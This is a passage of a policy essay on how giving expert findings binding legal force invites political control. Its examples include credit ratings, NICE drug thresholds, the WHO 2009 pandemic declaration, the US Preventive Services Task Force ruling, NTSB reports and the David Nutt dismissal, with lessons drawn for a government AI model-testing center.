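### Removing ratings from the rules

After many highly rated mortgage securities defaulted in the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Congress required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. Under Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, each agency had to find the places where its rules relied on ratings, remove them and substitute another standard of creditworthiness, according to CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings*.

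The work took more than a decade, and the SEC was still replacing ratings in one set of trading rules in June 2023, when it adopted a test that uses credit risk models. Lizarraga (2023), a commissioner, supported the choice and noted that the design was meant to limit evasion and manipulation. According to De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors’ over-reliance*, a main difficulty is the lack of a valid and universally accepted alternative. Researchers also can't easily tell whether delinking made ratings more accurate, because the Dodd-Frank Act also changed the agencies' legal liability and regulation, as Dimitrov describes in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*.

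Section 939A did not reach insurance companies' capital rules, which states set and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC had already replaced ratings in its rules for mortgage securities in 2009. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) reports that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital against these securities, instead of $19.36 billion under the old system. The new requirement covered expected losses but not the further losses of an unexpectedly bad year. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) found that insurers afterwards became much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded investments.

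The reform ended the rating agencies' influence over these capital charges, but it also gave insurers an easier rule. Regulators could have dropped ratings without making the requirement so lenient. As in Colorado, companies could lobby a different rule-writer after delinking.

### A finer scale and a search for kinder graders

For ordinary bonds, insurers' capital requirements still depend on ratings, and a 2021 reform made small differences between grades matter more. Previously, an insurer needed $0.39 of capital for every $100 of bonds rated from AAA to A−. After the NAIC replaced its six broad categories with twenty, the insurer needed $0.16 for AAA bonds and $1.02 for A− bonds. This removed the incentive to buy the riskiest bonds in each broad category, but it also meant that a rating even one notch higher reduced the capital an insurer needed.

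*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares life insurers that the reform hit harder with those it hit less. The more exposed insurers bought more bonds with private ratings, which an agency shows to selected investors instead of publishing. For an insurer one standard deviation more exposed, the privately rated share of its bonds rose by an extra 0.77 percentage points, about half the average share before the reform. The shift was strongest among insurers short of capital, and the gap between the two groups had not been widening before the reform.

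The private grades were also more lenient. Among bonds issued by the same company in the same quarter, the privately rated ones carried capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower than the publicly rated ones. Yet privately rated bonds paid almost one percentage point more interest than public ones with the same grade, so investors apparently saw more risk in them. Gschossmann and colleagues found that about half of the reform's apparent improvement in safety disappeared after they corrected for the lenient grades.

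This is unusually direct evidence that raising the stakes changes behavior. The insurers could buy bonds that a more generous agency had rated, so they didn't have to persuade any agency to change its opinion. A law that accepted test results from several approved AI laboratories would give developers a similar choice. However, Gschossmann and colleagues attribute only about $33 billion of demand for privately placed, privately rated debt to the reform, or 8% of the privately rated bonds that life insurers held at the end of 2024. Private lending was also growing for other reasons.

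Rating agencies then argued over the regulators' attempt to measure the problem. NAIC analysts examined 109 securities that had moved to private ratings, and found that nearly all had better grades than the NAIC's own staff would have given. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the average difference was 2.74 notches, and that it was larger at small agencies than at big ones. Fitch, one of the big agencies, used the data to criticize its smaller rivals. KBRA, a rival agency, objected that the sample was tiny, since insurers held 8,152 privately rated securities.

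In May 2025 the NAIC withdrew its report on private ratings for more editing, saying it was considering how the information "could be misconstrued or otherwise utilized in inappropriate ways" (NAIC, 2025). The notice does not mention pressure from a rating agency, and the objection to the sample was reasonable. But a regulator withdrew an advisory report while companies with money at stake were arguing over it. Researchers at Columbia later reached a similar conclusion that private ratings are inflated. According to Institutional Investor, they found privately rated bonds "twice as likely to impair yet are downgraded less often" than public bonds with the same rating. KBRA's *Private Credit* disputes the conclusion about inflation.

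The NAIC had also voted in August 2024 to let its staff challenge individual ratings, a form of intervening decision. Staff can ask a group of regulators to set a rating aside only if they disagree with the agency by at least three notches, and the average gap in the disputed sample was smaller than that. The power was due to start in January 2026, but the NAIC postponed it.

### Medicines that the NHS must fund

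England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new medicines are worth their price to the National Health Service (NHS). When it began in 1999, local health bodies could ignore its guidance. Since 2002 the NHS has had to fund the treatments that NICE recommends in its technology appraisals, normally within three months. Ministers created that duty because patients' access to a medicine depended on where they lived.

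The appraisals use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which equals one year of life in perfect health. NICE's committees estimate from the evidence how many QALYs a medicine adds and what each one costs compared with existing care. For two decades, according to NICE, a medicine typically had to cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY gained. Unlike the estimate, that threshold is a judgment about how much a year of healthy life is worth to a service with a limited budget.

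Companies fought NICE's advice before it had legal force. In 1999, after NICE advised against the flu drug Relenza, the chairman of Glaxo Wellcome, which made the drug, warned that the industry might leave Britain. NICE recommended Relenza for high-risk patients the following year, after considering further evidence. The funding duty did not yet exist, but the company had reason to object because the British market mattered to it and other countries watched NICE's decisions.

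In later disputes, ministers looked for ways around an unwelcome answer. When NICE rejected several drugs for multiple sclerosis in 2002, the government arranged to supply them anyway under a deal that tied their price to results. In 2005 the health secretary publicly pressed for wider use of the breast cancer drug Herceptin before NICE had appraised it for early-stage disease. In 2009, after protests over its draft rejection of kidney cancer drugs, NICE adopted more generous rules for life-extending treatments at the end of life. Under those rules it approved some expensive medicines that it would previously have rejected.

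In 2011 the government created the Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for cancer medicines that NICE had rejected or not yet appraised. Like Congress's exception for mammograms, the fund let politicians change the consequence of the experts' finding without changing the finding itself. It also gave companies less reason to lower their prices, since the NHS might pay even after a rejection. The fund overspent, and in 2016 the NHS changed it to fund promising drugs temporarily, with NICE deciding which ones qualified.

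#### The threshold becomes a term of trade

The largest change came from a trade negotiation. In December 2025 Britain agreed to pay more for new medicines, and the United States agreed to exempt British medicines from new tariffs. The deal would raise NICE's threshold to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, its first increase in 20 years. NICE estimated that it would then recommend three to five more medicines a year, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*.

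One minister acknowledged that ministers had no legal power to order the change (Parallel Parliament, *Prescription Drugs*, 2026), so the government amended NICE's regulations. Since March 24, 2026, the health secretary has been able to set the standard threshold, and NICE no longer has to consult the public on changes to its procedures that follow from such an order (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026). Many people who answered the government's consultation opposed dropping that requirement. The department replied that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that belonged to the elected government (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Government to implement changes to NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, 2026).

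That is a strong argument. The threshold affects how much of a public budget goes to medicines instead of nurses or operations, and voters can hold a minister responsible for it. Ministers took the power openly, and it covers only the threshold, not the evidence on any particular drug, so this is democratic direction by the definitions used so far.

But the threshold affects many findings at once. Suppose NICE's committee estimates that a cancer drug costs £32,000 per QALY. The drug would usually have failed in 2025 but could pass in 2026 with no new evidence. The new thresholds also apply to appraisals that were already under way. Because the NHS has to fund whatever passes, foreign negotiators could raise British spending on medicines by getting a single figure changed. If NICE's recommendations had still been optional, a higher threshold would have been worth much less to them. They might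 have demanded a spending target instead, so the duty to fund better explains why they asked for a higher threshold than why they made a demand at all.

The results are still in dispute. The drug industry's trade body estimated in November 2026 that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). That estimate comes from the companies that sell the medicines, and it does not address what other care the money could have bought. In September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to examine whether the deal was good value (Bone, 2026, *Parliamentary committees ask National Audit Office to look at UK–US pharmaceuticals deal*). Campaigners have announced a court challenge, which Dearden (2026) defends in *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*.

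### The pandemic declaration of 2009

On June 11, 2009, WHO declared the new H1N1 "swine flu" a pandemic. The declaration raised its alert to phase 6, the highest level, which activated vaccine contracts that several European governments, including Britain's, had signed years earlier. These "sleeping contracts" reserved factory capacity before an emergency, when every country would want the same vaccine. Few members of the public knew about them.

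Waiting for WHO appealed to governments because it gave both sides of the contract a clear signal. But phase 6 described how widely a virus was spreading, not how sick it made people. WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared it on the advice of an emergency committee. She was deciding whether the virus met the criteria for a pandemic, not how many doses Britain should buy. H1N1 was mild for most people, though it killed many younger people, and governments were left with large surpluses of vaccine. Britain could cancel its order with one manufacturer, Baxter, under a break clause, but it had no such clause with GlaxoSmithKline and had to negotiate a smaller delivery.

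In June 2010 the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier guidance on pandemic flu had received money from companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. WHO had not published those interests alongside the guidance. It was also keeping secret the names of all emergency committee members except the chair, to protect them from outside influence. Critics noticed that a few weeks before declaring the pandemic, WHO had removed a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from its website. Some suspected that it had made a pandemic easier to declare in order to help the manufacturers.

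That same month, a report by the British politician Paul Flynn for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly criticized WHO and national governments for secrecy, wasted money and unjustified fear. The payments justified questions, but they did not show that anyone had bought the declaration. Flu experts often work with the companies that make flu vaccines, and the virus had met the published criteria for spread.

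An independent committee under Harvey Fineberg, an American public health expert, reviewed the episode and in 2011 reported finding no evidence of misconduct. It also criticized WHO for not clearly explaining its definition of a pandemic and for keeping the emergency committee's membership secret throughout the emergency. WHO's rules provided for the review and its director-general appointed the reviewers, which gave critics a reason to doubt them. But none of the critics produced evidence that a company had changed the decision.

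The secrecy did harm even if every adviser was honest. The public could not easily see which companies would profit from a declaration, because the contracts were confidential, and had no way to check whether the anonymous advisers had ties to those companies. When journalists uncovered the connections a year later, WHO had to defend a public health judgment as though it had been a purchasing decision. It published the advisers' names and declared interests only in August 2010, when it announced that the pandemic was over. Nobody can say how much of the lost trust came from the contracts, since many people were also angry that the warnings had seemed exaggerated.

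The contracts could have avoided some of this with a published trigger and a requirement that a health minister confirm each order after looking at the severity of the disease. WHO moved in that direction in its 2013 guidance on pandemic flu, which separated the global phases from national decisions and advised each country to act on its own assessment of the risk.

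## How binding effect can bring political control by law

British ministers deliberately took control of NICE's threshold by amending its regulations. In the United States, a cabinet secretary can gain control of an expert panel without anyone lobbying for it, because the Constitution limits who may make decisions that bind other people. If Congress gives the experts' advice legal force, a court may conclude that a politician must be able to choose the experts, dismiss them or overrule them. The people who argue for that control in court may be the ones who want the advice to keep its legal force.

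### How Task Force members became officers

The Constitution's Appointments Clause governs how "Officers of the United States" are appointed. An officer holds a continuing position and exercises significant authority under federal law. The president nominates principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, and the Senate confirms them. Inferior officers work under someone the Senate has confirmed, and Congress may let the president alone, a court or the head of a department appoint them. The clause doesn't apply to people who only give advice.

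The US Preventive Services Task Force, the panel that grades preventive care, gave only advice for its first 26 years. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025), the US Supreme Court majority said the panel's members "were not officers at all" before 2010. That year, the Affordable Care Act required insurers to pay for services that the panel graded A or B. The members' medical work stayed much the same, but their new power to decide which services insurers must pay for made them officers.

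The director of a research agency inside the health department continued to choose the members for 13 years, although only a department head or the president could lawfully do so. In June 2023, after a lawsuit exposed the problem, the health secretary personally reappointed the members, and secretaries have made the appointments since.

Braidwood Management, a health and wellness company with about 70 employees, had brought that lawsuit with other businesses and individuals who objected to the coverage rules. They argued that the panel's members were principal officers whom the Senate had never confirmed. If they were right, the government could not make them cover services because of grades the panel had issued since 2010, and other employers could have raised the same objection.

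A federal appeals court agreed with them, relying on a clause that Congress added in 2010 to protect the panel from politics. The clause calls for the panel's members and their advice to be "independent" and, "to the extent practicable", free of political pressure. The judges reasoned that the panel could not be independent in this way if a politician supervised it. Its members therefore had no supervisor below the president, so they had to be principal officers. This reading made the clause the main threat to the panel's legal power.

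### The powers that saved the coverage rule

The Biden and Trump administrations both defended the coverage rule by arguing that the health secretary already controlled the Task Force. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court agreed in a 6–3 decision. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion relied on two of the secretary's powers.

The secretary can remove the Task Force's members, because an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them and no statute protected these members. The secretary can also block a recommendation, according to the majority. The coverage rule mentions no veto, only a wait of at least a year before insurers must pay. But the majority read the rule together with older statutes that put the Public Health Service under the secretary's direction, and concluded that the secretary can use the year to declare that a recommendation is not "in effect". If the secretary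 does nothing, coverage still follows automatically.

Kavanaugh also explained that a secretary could combine the powers by asking the panel to withdraw a recommendation, removing the members who refuse, and asking their replacements to rescind it. The majority added that a secretary could "at least in some situations" obtain an A or B grade by replacing members who would not give one.

That left the statute's promise of independence with little effect. The majority read "independent" to mean that members should not act as agents of their own universities, hospitals and professional associations. It took "to the extent practicable" to show that Congress expected some political pressure. Even on a broader reading, the promise would protect members only while they drafted their advice, and the secretary could still block it.

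Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, dissented. Thomas thought Congress had made the Task Force independent of the secretary because experts were better placed to judge scientific evidence. He noted that the government had said on its website that the Task Force's work did not need the department's approval. He also found no statute that clearly let the secretary appoint the members, which meant that the president and Senate had to appoint them.

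Thomas's reading fits the word "independent" better than the majority's. But it would have invalidated the members' appointments without keeping politics out, since the Senate would have voted on 16 unpaid doctors and researchers and the president could have fired any of them at will. No justice suggested that experts could both bind insurers and be free from political control.

The Regulatory Review's *The Price of Preserving Preventive Services Coverage* (2025) called the decision a victory for more than 150 million privately insured people. Part of the downside was clear by September 2026, when Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had filled half the panel's seats.

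His power did not come only from the coverage rule, since no law protected the members from dismissal before 2010 either. But while the panel was advisory, Congress could have protected them or let a less political official choose them. It gave similar protection to certain research ethics boards, also in the Public Health Service, whose members can be removed only for good cause. Once the grades were binding, a politician had to have some control over the panel, but how much is uncertain. The Court had earlier accepted patent judges who could be dismissed only for cause, because a superior could review their decisions, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that *Braidwood* left unclear how the power to remove officials interacts with the power to reverse their decisions.

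### What remains of independence after Slaughter

A year later the Court removed the most familiar protection regulators had from the president, a legal limit on his power to fire them. Under a 1914 statute, the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." The Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress copied it for many other agencies. In March 2025 President Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds.

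The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) held, again by six votes to three, that the limit was unconstitutional, and overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, and that because this power belongs to the president, the president must be able to dismiss the people using it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

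Some bodies can still be independent. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. The Court left open whether Congress can still protect inferior officers. Roberts also accepted that a body exercising "no part of the executive power" may stay independent. He contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress.

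That distinction matters for AI testing because a body that only tests models and publishes reports has a better claim to leaders protected from removal than one whose reports bar companies from a market. The claim is far from secure, since the Court declined to define executive power and a center inside the Commerce Department mostly assists the executive branch. A law that attached automatic consequences to the center's findings would weaken that claim further.

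A US budget law from the 1980s shows how a report with binding effect can come under political control. In 1985 Congress told the comptroller general, who heads its audit office, to calculate and report the spending cuts needed to meet deficit targets. The president then had to order those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), because Congress could remove the comptroller general and so could not give that official power to execute the law. The next year Congress gave the calculation to the president's budget office. The comptroller general could still publish nonbinding estimates.

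Congress can still make an agency harder to control in other ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. But either rule could keep a testing body from publishing anything if the president fired enough of its members.

### Limits on private bodies

Congress might try to avoid all this by relying on testers outside government, whom no president appoints. Other constitutional limits then apply.

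The classic case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and representatives of most miners agree on maximum working hours that bound every other producer. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the companies making the rules could have interests opposed to those of the companies bound by them. Four years later, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

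The litigation over Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, is closer to AI testing because it involved performance standards. A 2008 law had Amtrak and a federal agency jointly write punctuality standards. Freight railroads own most of the track that Amtrak uses, and poor results could expose them to an investigation and damages. An appeals court struck down the arrangement in 2013 because it considered Amtrak a private company. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015, citing the government's control of Amtrak.

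In 2016 the appeals court also held that a company with its own commercial interests could not regulate its competitors, whether or not it was part of the government. It objected as well to a clause that let an arbitrator settle disagreements between Amtrak and the agency. In 2018 it struck down only that clause, because without it Amtrak could no longer impose a standard that the agency opposed.

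The U.S. Supreme Court restated the rule on private advice in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), decided the same day as *Braidwood*. The case concerned fees that telecommunications companies pay to subsidize phone and internet service. A private company estimates the program's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the fees. The Court upheld the scheme because the FCC kept all decision-making authority and used the company only for "non-binding advice", in the words of SCOTUSblog's page on the case. The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget, as the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, notes in its summary.

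The government's approval can be casual. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes the Court's view that private advice needs an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Under the FCC's rules, the company's projections count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days. An official may therefore accept every recommendation a private body makes, as long as the official has the power to reject them.

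Judges still disagree about how much control the government must keep over a private authority. A 2020 law lets a private authority propose and enforce rules on doping and safety in horse racing, under the FTC's oversight. After *Consumers' Research*, the Sixth Circuit upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) reached the opposite result on enforcement because it found too little federal oversight of that power (FBT Gibbons, *Off to the Races*, 2026). Oklahoma and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to review the law.

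State constitutions can be stricter, especially about dynamic references. Pennsylvania used to have doctors rate injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association, and a low rating could limit a worker's benefits. The state's supreme court struck down this requirement in 2017 because it let a private association change the law by revising its book. Legislators responded the next year by naming the sixth edition in the law.

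New Mexico's supreme court accepted a similar reference to the same AMA guide in 1996, partly because the AMA wrote it for doctors generally, not to decide compensation claims. A state law citing the latest edition of a widely used AI standard might survive on the same reasoning. A law citing a standard written specifically to trigger it would be harder to defend. Some state courts also object to adopting future federal rules in advance, so a law that adopts whatever NIST publishes next might not survive, even though NIST is a public agency.

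### When advice can be challenged in court

Legal effect can also expose a government adviser to lawsuits. Companies can usually challenge an agency's action in federal court only if the action is final. Under the usual test, set in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished deciding and "legal consequences will flow" from the decision.

The Fish and Wildlife Service told another federal agency that running an irrigation project as planned would endanger two species of fish, and it recommended minimum water levels in the reservoirs. Ranchers and irrigation districts that stood to lose water sued the service. The government argued that the other agency had made the final decision and could have ignored the advice. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the advice had a "virtually determinative effect". An agency that ignored it would have to explain why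 and would risk penalties if protected fish died.

A report without legal consequences is much harder to challenge in court. In 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer in people, and tobacco companies sued. A trial judge threw out much of the report in 1998. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2002, holding that courts could not review the report because it regulated no one, even though employers and local governments relied on it.

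If nobody had to act on CAISI's finding that model M gives material help with a cyberattack, courts would probably treat it like the tobacco report. A purchasing ban based on the finding would make it more like the fish case, and M's developer could then ask a judge to decide whether the testers had ignored evidence or explained their reasoning badly. That could be healthy, because a developer with a good argument could take it to court instead of to a politician. But a lawsuit takes staff time, and a small center might soften a finding to avoid one.

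In *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder in Dublin sued the supplier of stone that had cracked a building's floors, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonized European standard. The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard "forms part of EU law". A private organization had written it, but the European Commission had requested it, supervised the process and published the reference that gave it legal effect.

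The ruling gave judges authority over the text but did not require politicians to appoint or dismiss the volunteers who draft such standards. In 2024 the same court relied on the ruling to hold that the public had a right of access to several toy safety standards, which people previously had to pay to read. The EU exercises political control mainly through the Commission's decision whether to publish a reference to a standard, and outsiders can see that decision.

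### If a private evaluator's failing grade barred a purchase

Suppose Congress bans federal agencies from buying any AI model that fails a named private evaluator's tests. The evaluator is a nonprofit with skilled testers and no ties to the White House. A model fails, and agencies stop buying it the same day.

The government's best defense is that it is only choosing what to buy. The ban doesn't force M's developer to change the model or stop selling it to others, whereas the coal producers in 1936 had to obey their rivals. Federal programs have also relied on private judgments for decades. In 1984 an appeals court rejected a challenge by patients at a psychiatric hospital in Trenton, New Jersey, that had lost federal health funding along with its private accreditation. But the judges relied on the fact that the health secretary still had authority over the decision, and no official would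 have that authority under the hypothetical ban.

The developer would cite *Consumers' Research* to argue that a private verdict cannot take effect without an agency's approval. If the evaluator also sold consulting to M's rivals, the developer would have a second argument from the Amtrak case. No court has ruled on a ban like this one. The government might win because it has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator, but a cautious drafter wouldn't count on that.

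The obvious fix is to let an official, perhaps the head of the General Services Administration, approve or reject each failing grade. The official could approve nearly all of them but still reject the failing grade of one model whose developer had allies in the White House. Anyone who wanted a different result would also know which official to lobby.

Congress could instead move the testing into government. Whoever made the final decision on a binding grade would then probably be an officer, and a department head would need power to supervise or dismiss that person. This would change little for CAISI, which is already under the commerce secretary, but it would matter much more for an outside panel chosen by universities or scientific societies, because Congress could no longer let those groups make the final choice of members.

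### Whether political control is a defect

Supporters of political accountability reply that democratic government should work this way. Nobody elected the Task Force, and its grades affect what millions of people pay for insurance. If experts can impose such costs, voters need someone they can remove when the experts get it wrong. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* argues that officials shielded from dismissal face no meaningful check on their power. Roberts added that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics, because members of Congress gain influence over them instead.

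The reply is strong where a decision involves values, such as how much risk from M the government should accept. *Braidwood* quotes an attractive model for dividing the work, in which experts first reach an impartial decision and a "politically accountable officer" then makes an open decision and takes responsibility for it.

Democratic accountability is a much weaker defense of replacing the experts than of overruling them. A secretary who overrules a failing grade has to do it openly, and voters can compare the experts' report with the secretary's reasons. A secretary who dismisses testers until a new group passes M gets the same result with expert approval, and the original finding may never be published. *Braidwood* permits both. Under the definitions used for CAISI, choosing testers for the answer they will give is politicization, though an open veto can be democratic direction.

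Elections are also a blunt check on technical findings, since few people will base their vote for president on one model's test results. Slaughter had argued that independence lets a board decide on the merits and the facts, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Gorsuch agreed that the president could fire her but still warned that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". He described a business out of favor with the White House that survives one agency's investigation, then faces a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution based on a third agency's rules. A developer in that position could hardly see an adverse test result as neutral if it came from a center under the same president, even if the testers had been honest.

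## Advisory bodies whose findings bind no one

If giving experts' findings legal effect exposes the experts to pressure, those whose advice binds nobody should face less pressure. They may also be easier to ignore, which is the usual reason for wanting to give advice legal effect. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes and other transport accidents, is a good test of both ideas because Congress restricted the legal use of its reports.

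### An investigator separate from the regulator

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 within the new Department of Transportation. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and writes aviation safety rules. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario. The crew landed safely, and the board recommended changes to the door. Instead of ordering them, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to fix the problem voluntarily. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

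Crash investigators often have to ask whether the regulator contributed to an accident. Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board an independent agency in a 1974 law, reasoning that the board could not do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other agency. The board has five members with five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The statute lets the president dismiss them only for cause.

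The NTSB can demand evidence, and it hears appeals from pilots whose licenses the FAA has suspended, but nobody has to follow its safety recommendations. When a recommendation is addressed to the Department of Transportation, the secretary only has to respond within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

### Why the reports stay out of damages suits

A federal statute bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over the accident. The rule dates from a 1938 aviation law. The board gives two reasons for it in its regulations: Congress wanted to keep the board out of other people's lawsuits, and an official finding on the cause of a crash might influence a jury too much.

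Courts still admit much of the underlying evidence. In *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999), a federal appeals court explained that the factual reports of individual investigators are admissible, but the board's own report, which includes its conclusion about the probable cause, is not. Investigators may testify about what they found, but not about what they think caused the crash. Each side then hires its own experts to argue about the cause.

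Lawyers in the Roundup cases could show jurors IARC's classification of glyphosate, but lawyers in air-crash cases can't show jurors the crash investigation report. Suppose that families bring $500 million of claims after a crash, and that a report blaming the aircraft's manufacturer would raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80% if jurors could read it. The manufacturer would then have $150 million at stake in the report's wording. Barring the report from evidence removes most of that stake, but not all of it, because the families' lawyers can still read the report and look for an expert who will testify to the same conclusion.

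Companies also have an unusual opportunity to influence the NTSB. The board asks airlines and manufacturers to help with its investigations as "parties" because they know the equipment best, though it excludes their lawyers and insurers. The research organization RAND warned in 1999 that companies facing large lawsuits had a conflict of interest in this role. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash after the company published information blaming the driver. Tesla said it had left by choice. Two years later the board found that the design of Tesla's driver assistance system had contributed to the crash, so the dispute did not obviously soften its conclusions.

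### How often people follow the advice

The agencies and companies that the NTSB advises have, by its own count, acted acceptably on roughly four-fifths of its recommendations. That is close to the 80% case in the earlier calculation about model M, in which automatic effect added little to the stakes and brought little benefit. An advisory body can therefore have a lot of influence if its staff are skilled, its reputation is good, and refusing its recommendations is embarrassing.

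The figure flatters the board somewhat. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, and it counts a different solution as a success if the board finds it acceptable. It also says nothing about how long people took to act, or how serious the rejected recommendations were. Some of the refusals and delays have been very costly:

| Recommendation | First made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that stop trains automatically before a collision | 1970 | Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. Railroads finished installing them in 2020. |
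| Child seats for passengers under two on planes | 1990, after an infant held on an adult's lap died in a crash | The FAA declined to require them in 2005. |
| Reserve buoyancy for amphibious "duck boats" | 2000, after a sinking in Arkansas killed 13 people | Most operators did not add it. In 2018 another boat sank in Missouri, and 17 people died. Congress acted in 2022. |
| Video recorders in airliner cockpits | 2000 | The FAA has not required them, and pilots' unions object on privacy grounds. |

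The train and duck boat cases support the argument for making findings binding, but the child seat case fits it less well. The FAA reasoned that if parents had to buy a ticket for every infant, some families would drive instead, and more children would die on the roads than the rule would save in the air. That estimate depends on how many families would switch to driving, but the concern is reasonable, and the NTSB's crash investigators were not the obvious people to assess it. If the recommendation had taken effect automatically, the FAA would have had no chance to raise the concern.

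Tesla shows how easily a company can ignore the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using automated steering in conditions it wasn't designed for. Five replied, but in 2020 the board's chairman complained that Tesla had not answered after more than two years.

### Political pressure on the NTSB

In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The next day, when the National Transportation Safety Board had barely begun its investigation, President Trump suggested that diversity policies at the FAA were to blame. In May the White House dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, without publicly giving a reason, and Brown sued.

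The board does not appear to have followed the president's suggestion. In January 2026 it mainly blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route too close to the path of landing planes. But Brown's removal shows that a president may try to change a body's membership even when its recommendations bind no one. The decision in *Slaughter* has made the members' protection against dismissal doubtful, although the NTSB can argue more plausibly than most agencies that it mainly investigates and informs.

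About a month after Brown's dismissal, Kennedy removed all 17 members of ACIP, the vaccine committee whose advice decided insurance coverage. The same administration had removed only one member, Brown, from a body whose advice was optional. The difference is what one would expect if legal effect made a body more worth controlling, but Kennedy's long quarrel with vaccine experts would explain it just as well.

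### A review board closed in mid-investigation

The Biden administration modeled the Cyber Safety Review Board on the National Transportation Safety Board. The board, which began work in 2022, brought together officials and private security experts to study major computer intrusions. It could not compel anyone to produce documents or follow its recommendations. Some members worked for competitors of the companies under review, so the board relied on recusals to manage conflicts of interest.

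In its best-known report, published in April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board blamed "avoidable errors" at Microsoft for an intrusion in which Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials. Two months later, Microsoft's president told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, which gave it a strong reason to respond even though the findings were not legally binding.

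On January 20, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships on its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone companies. There is no good evidence that those companies asked for the closure, though they may have been relieved by it, and the order also covered committees on many unrelated subjects. The closure is better evidence of how easily an advisory body can be shut down, since an official ended the investigation with a memo and did not have to dispute any findings.

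### The dismissal of David Nutt

In Britain, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises ministers on how strictly the law should treat each drug. Ministers must consult it before they change a drug's legal class, but they can reject its advice. In 2008 the council recommended leaving cannabis in class C, the lowest, but the government moved it up to class B. In February 2009 the council recommended moving ecstasy down from class A, and the home secretary refused.

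David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council. In October 2009 a research center published a lecture in which he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Home Secretary Alan Johnson told him to resign, saying that he could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members of the council resigned within two weeks.

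Johnson's distinction between giving advice and campaigning for it was reasonable. But scientists who can't defend their findings in public are less useful to everyone except the minister, and the sacking gave other advisers a reason to be careful. The dispute also shows that advisory status does not always protect experts. Because the council's advice was not binding, ministers had to reject it openly, and the press could criticize each rejection more easily while the chairman kept explaining why ministers were wrong. If the advice had taken effect automatically, a minister could at least have blamed the experts for an unpopular result.

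Making advice binding would remove one motive for silencing experts but strengthen another, because a minister who strongly opposed their findings would still have a reason to replace them.

### The American AI testing center since 2025

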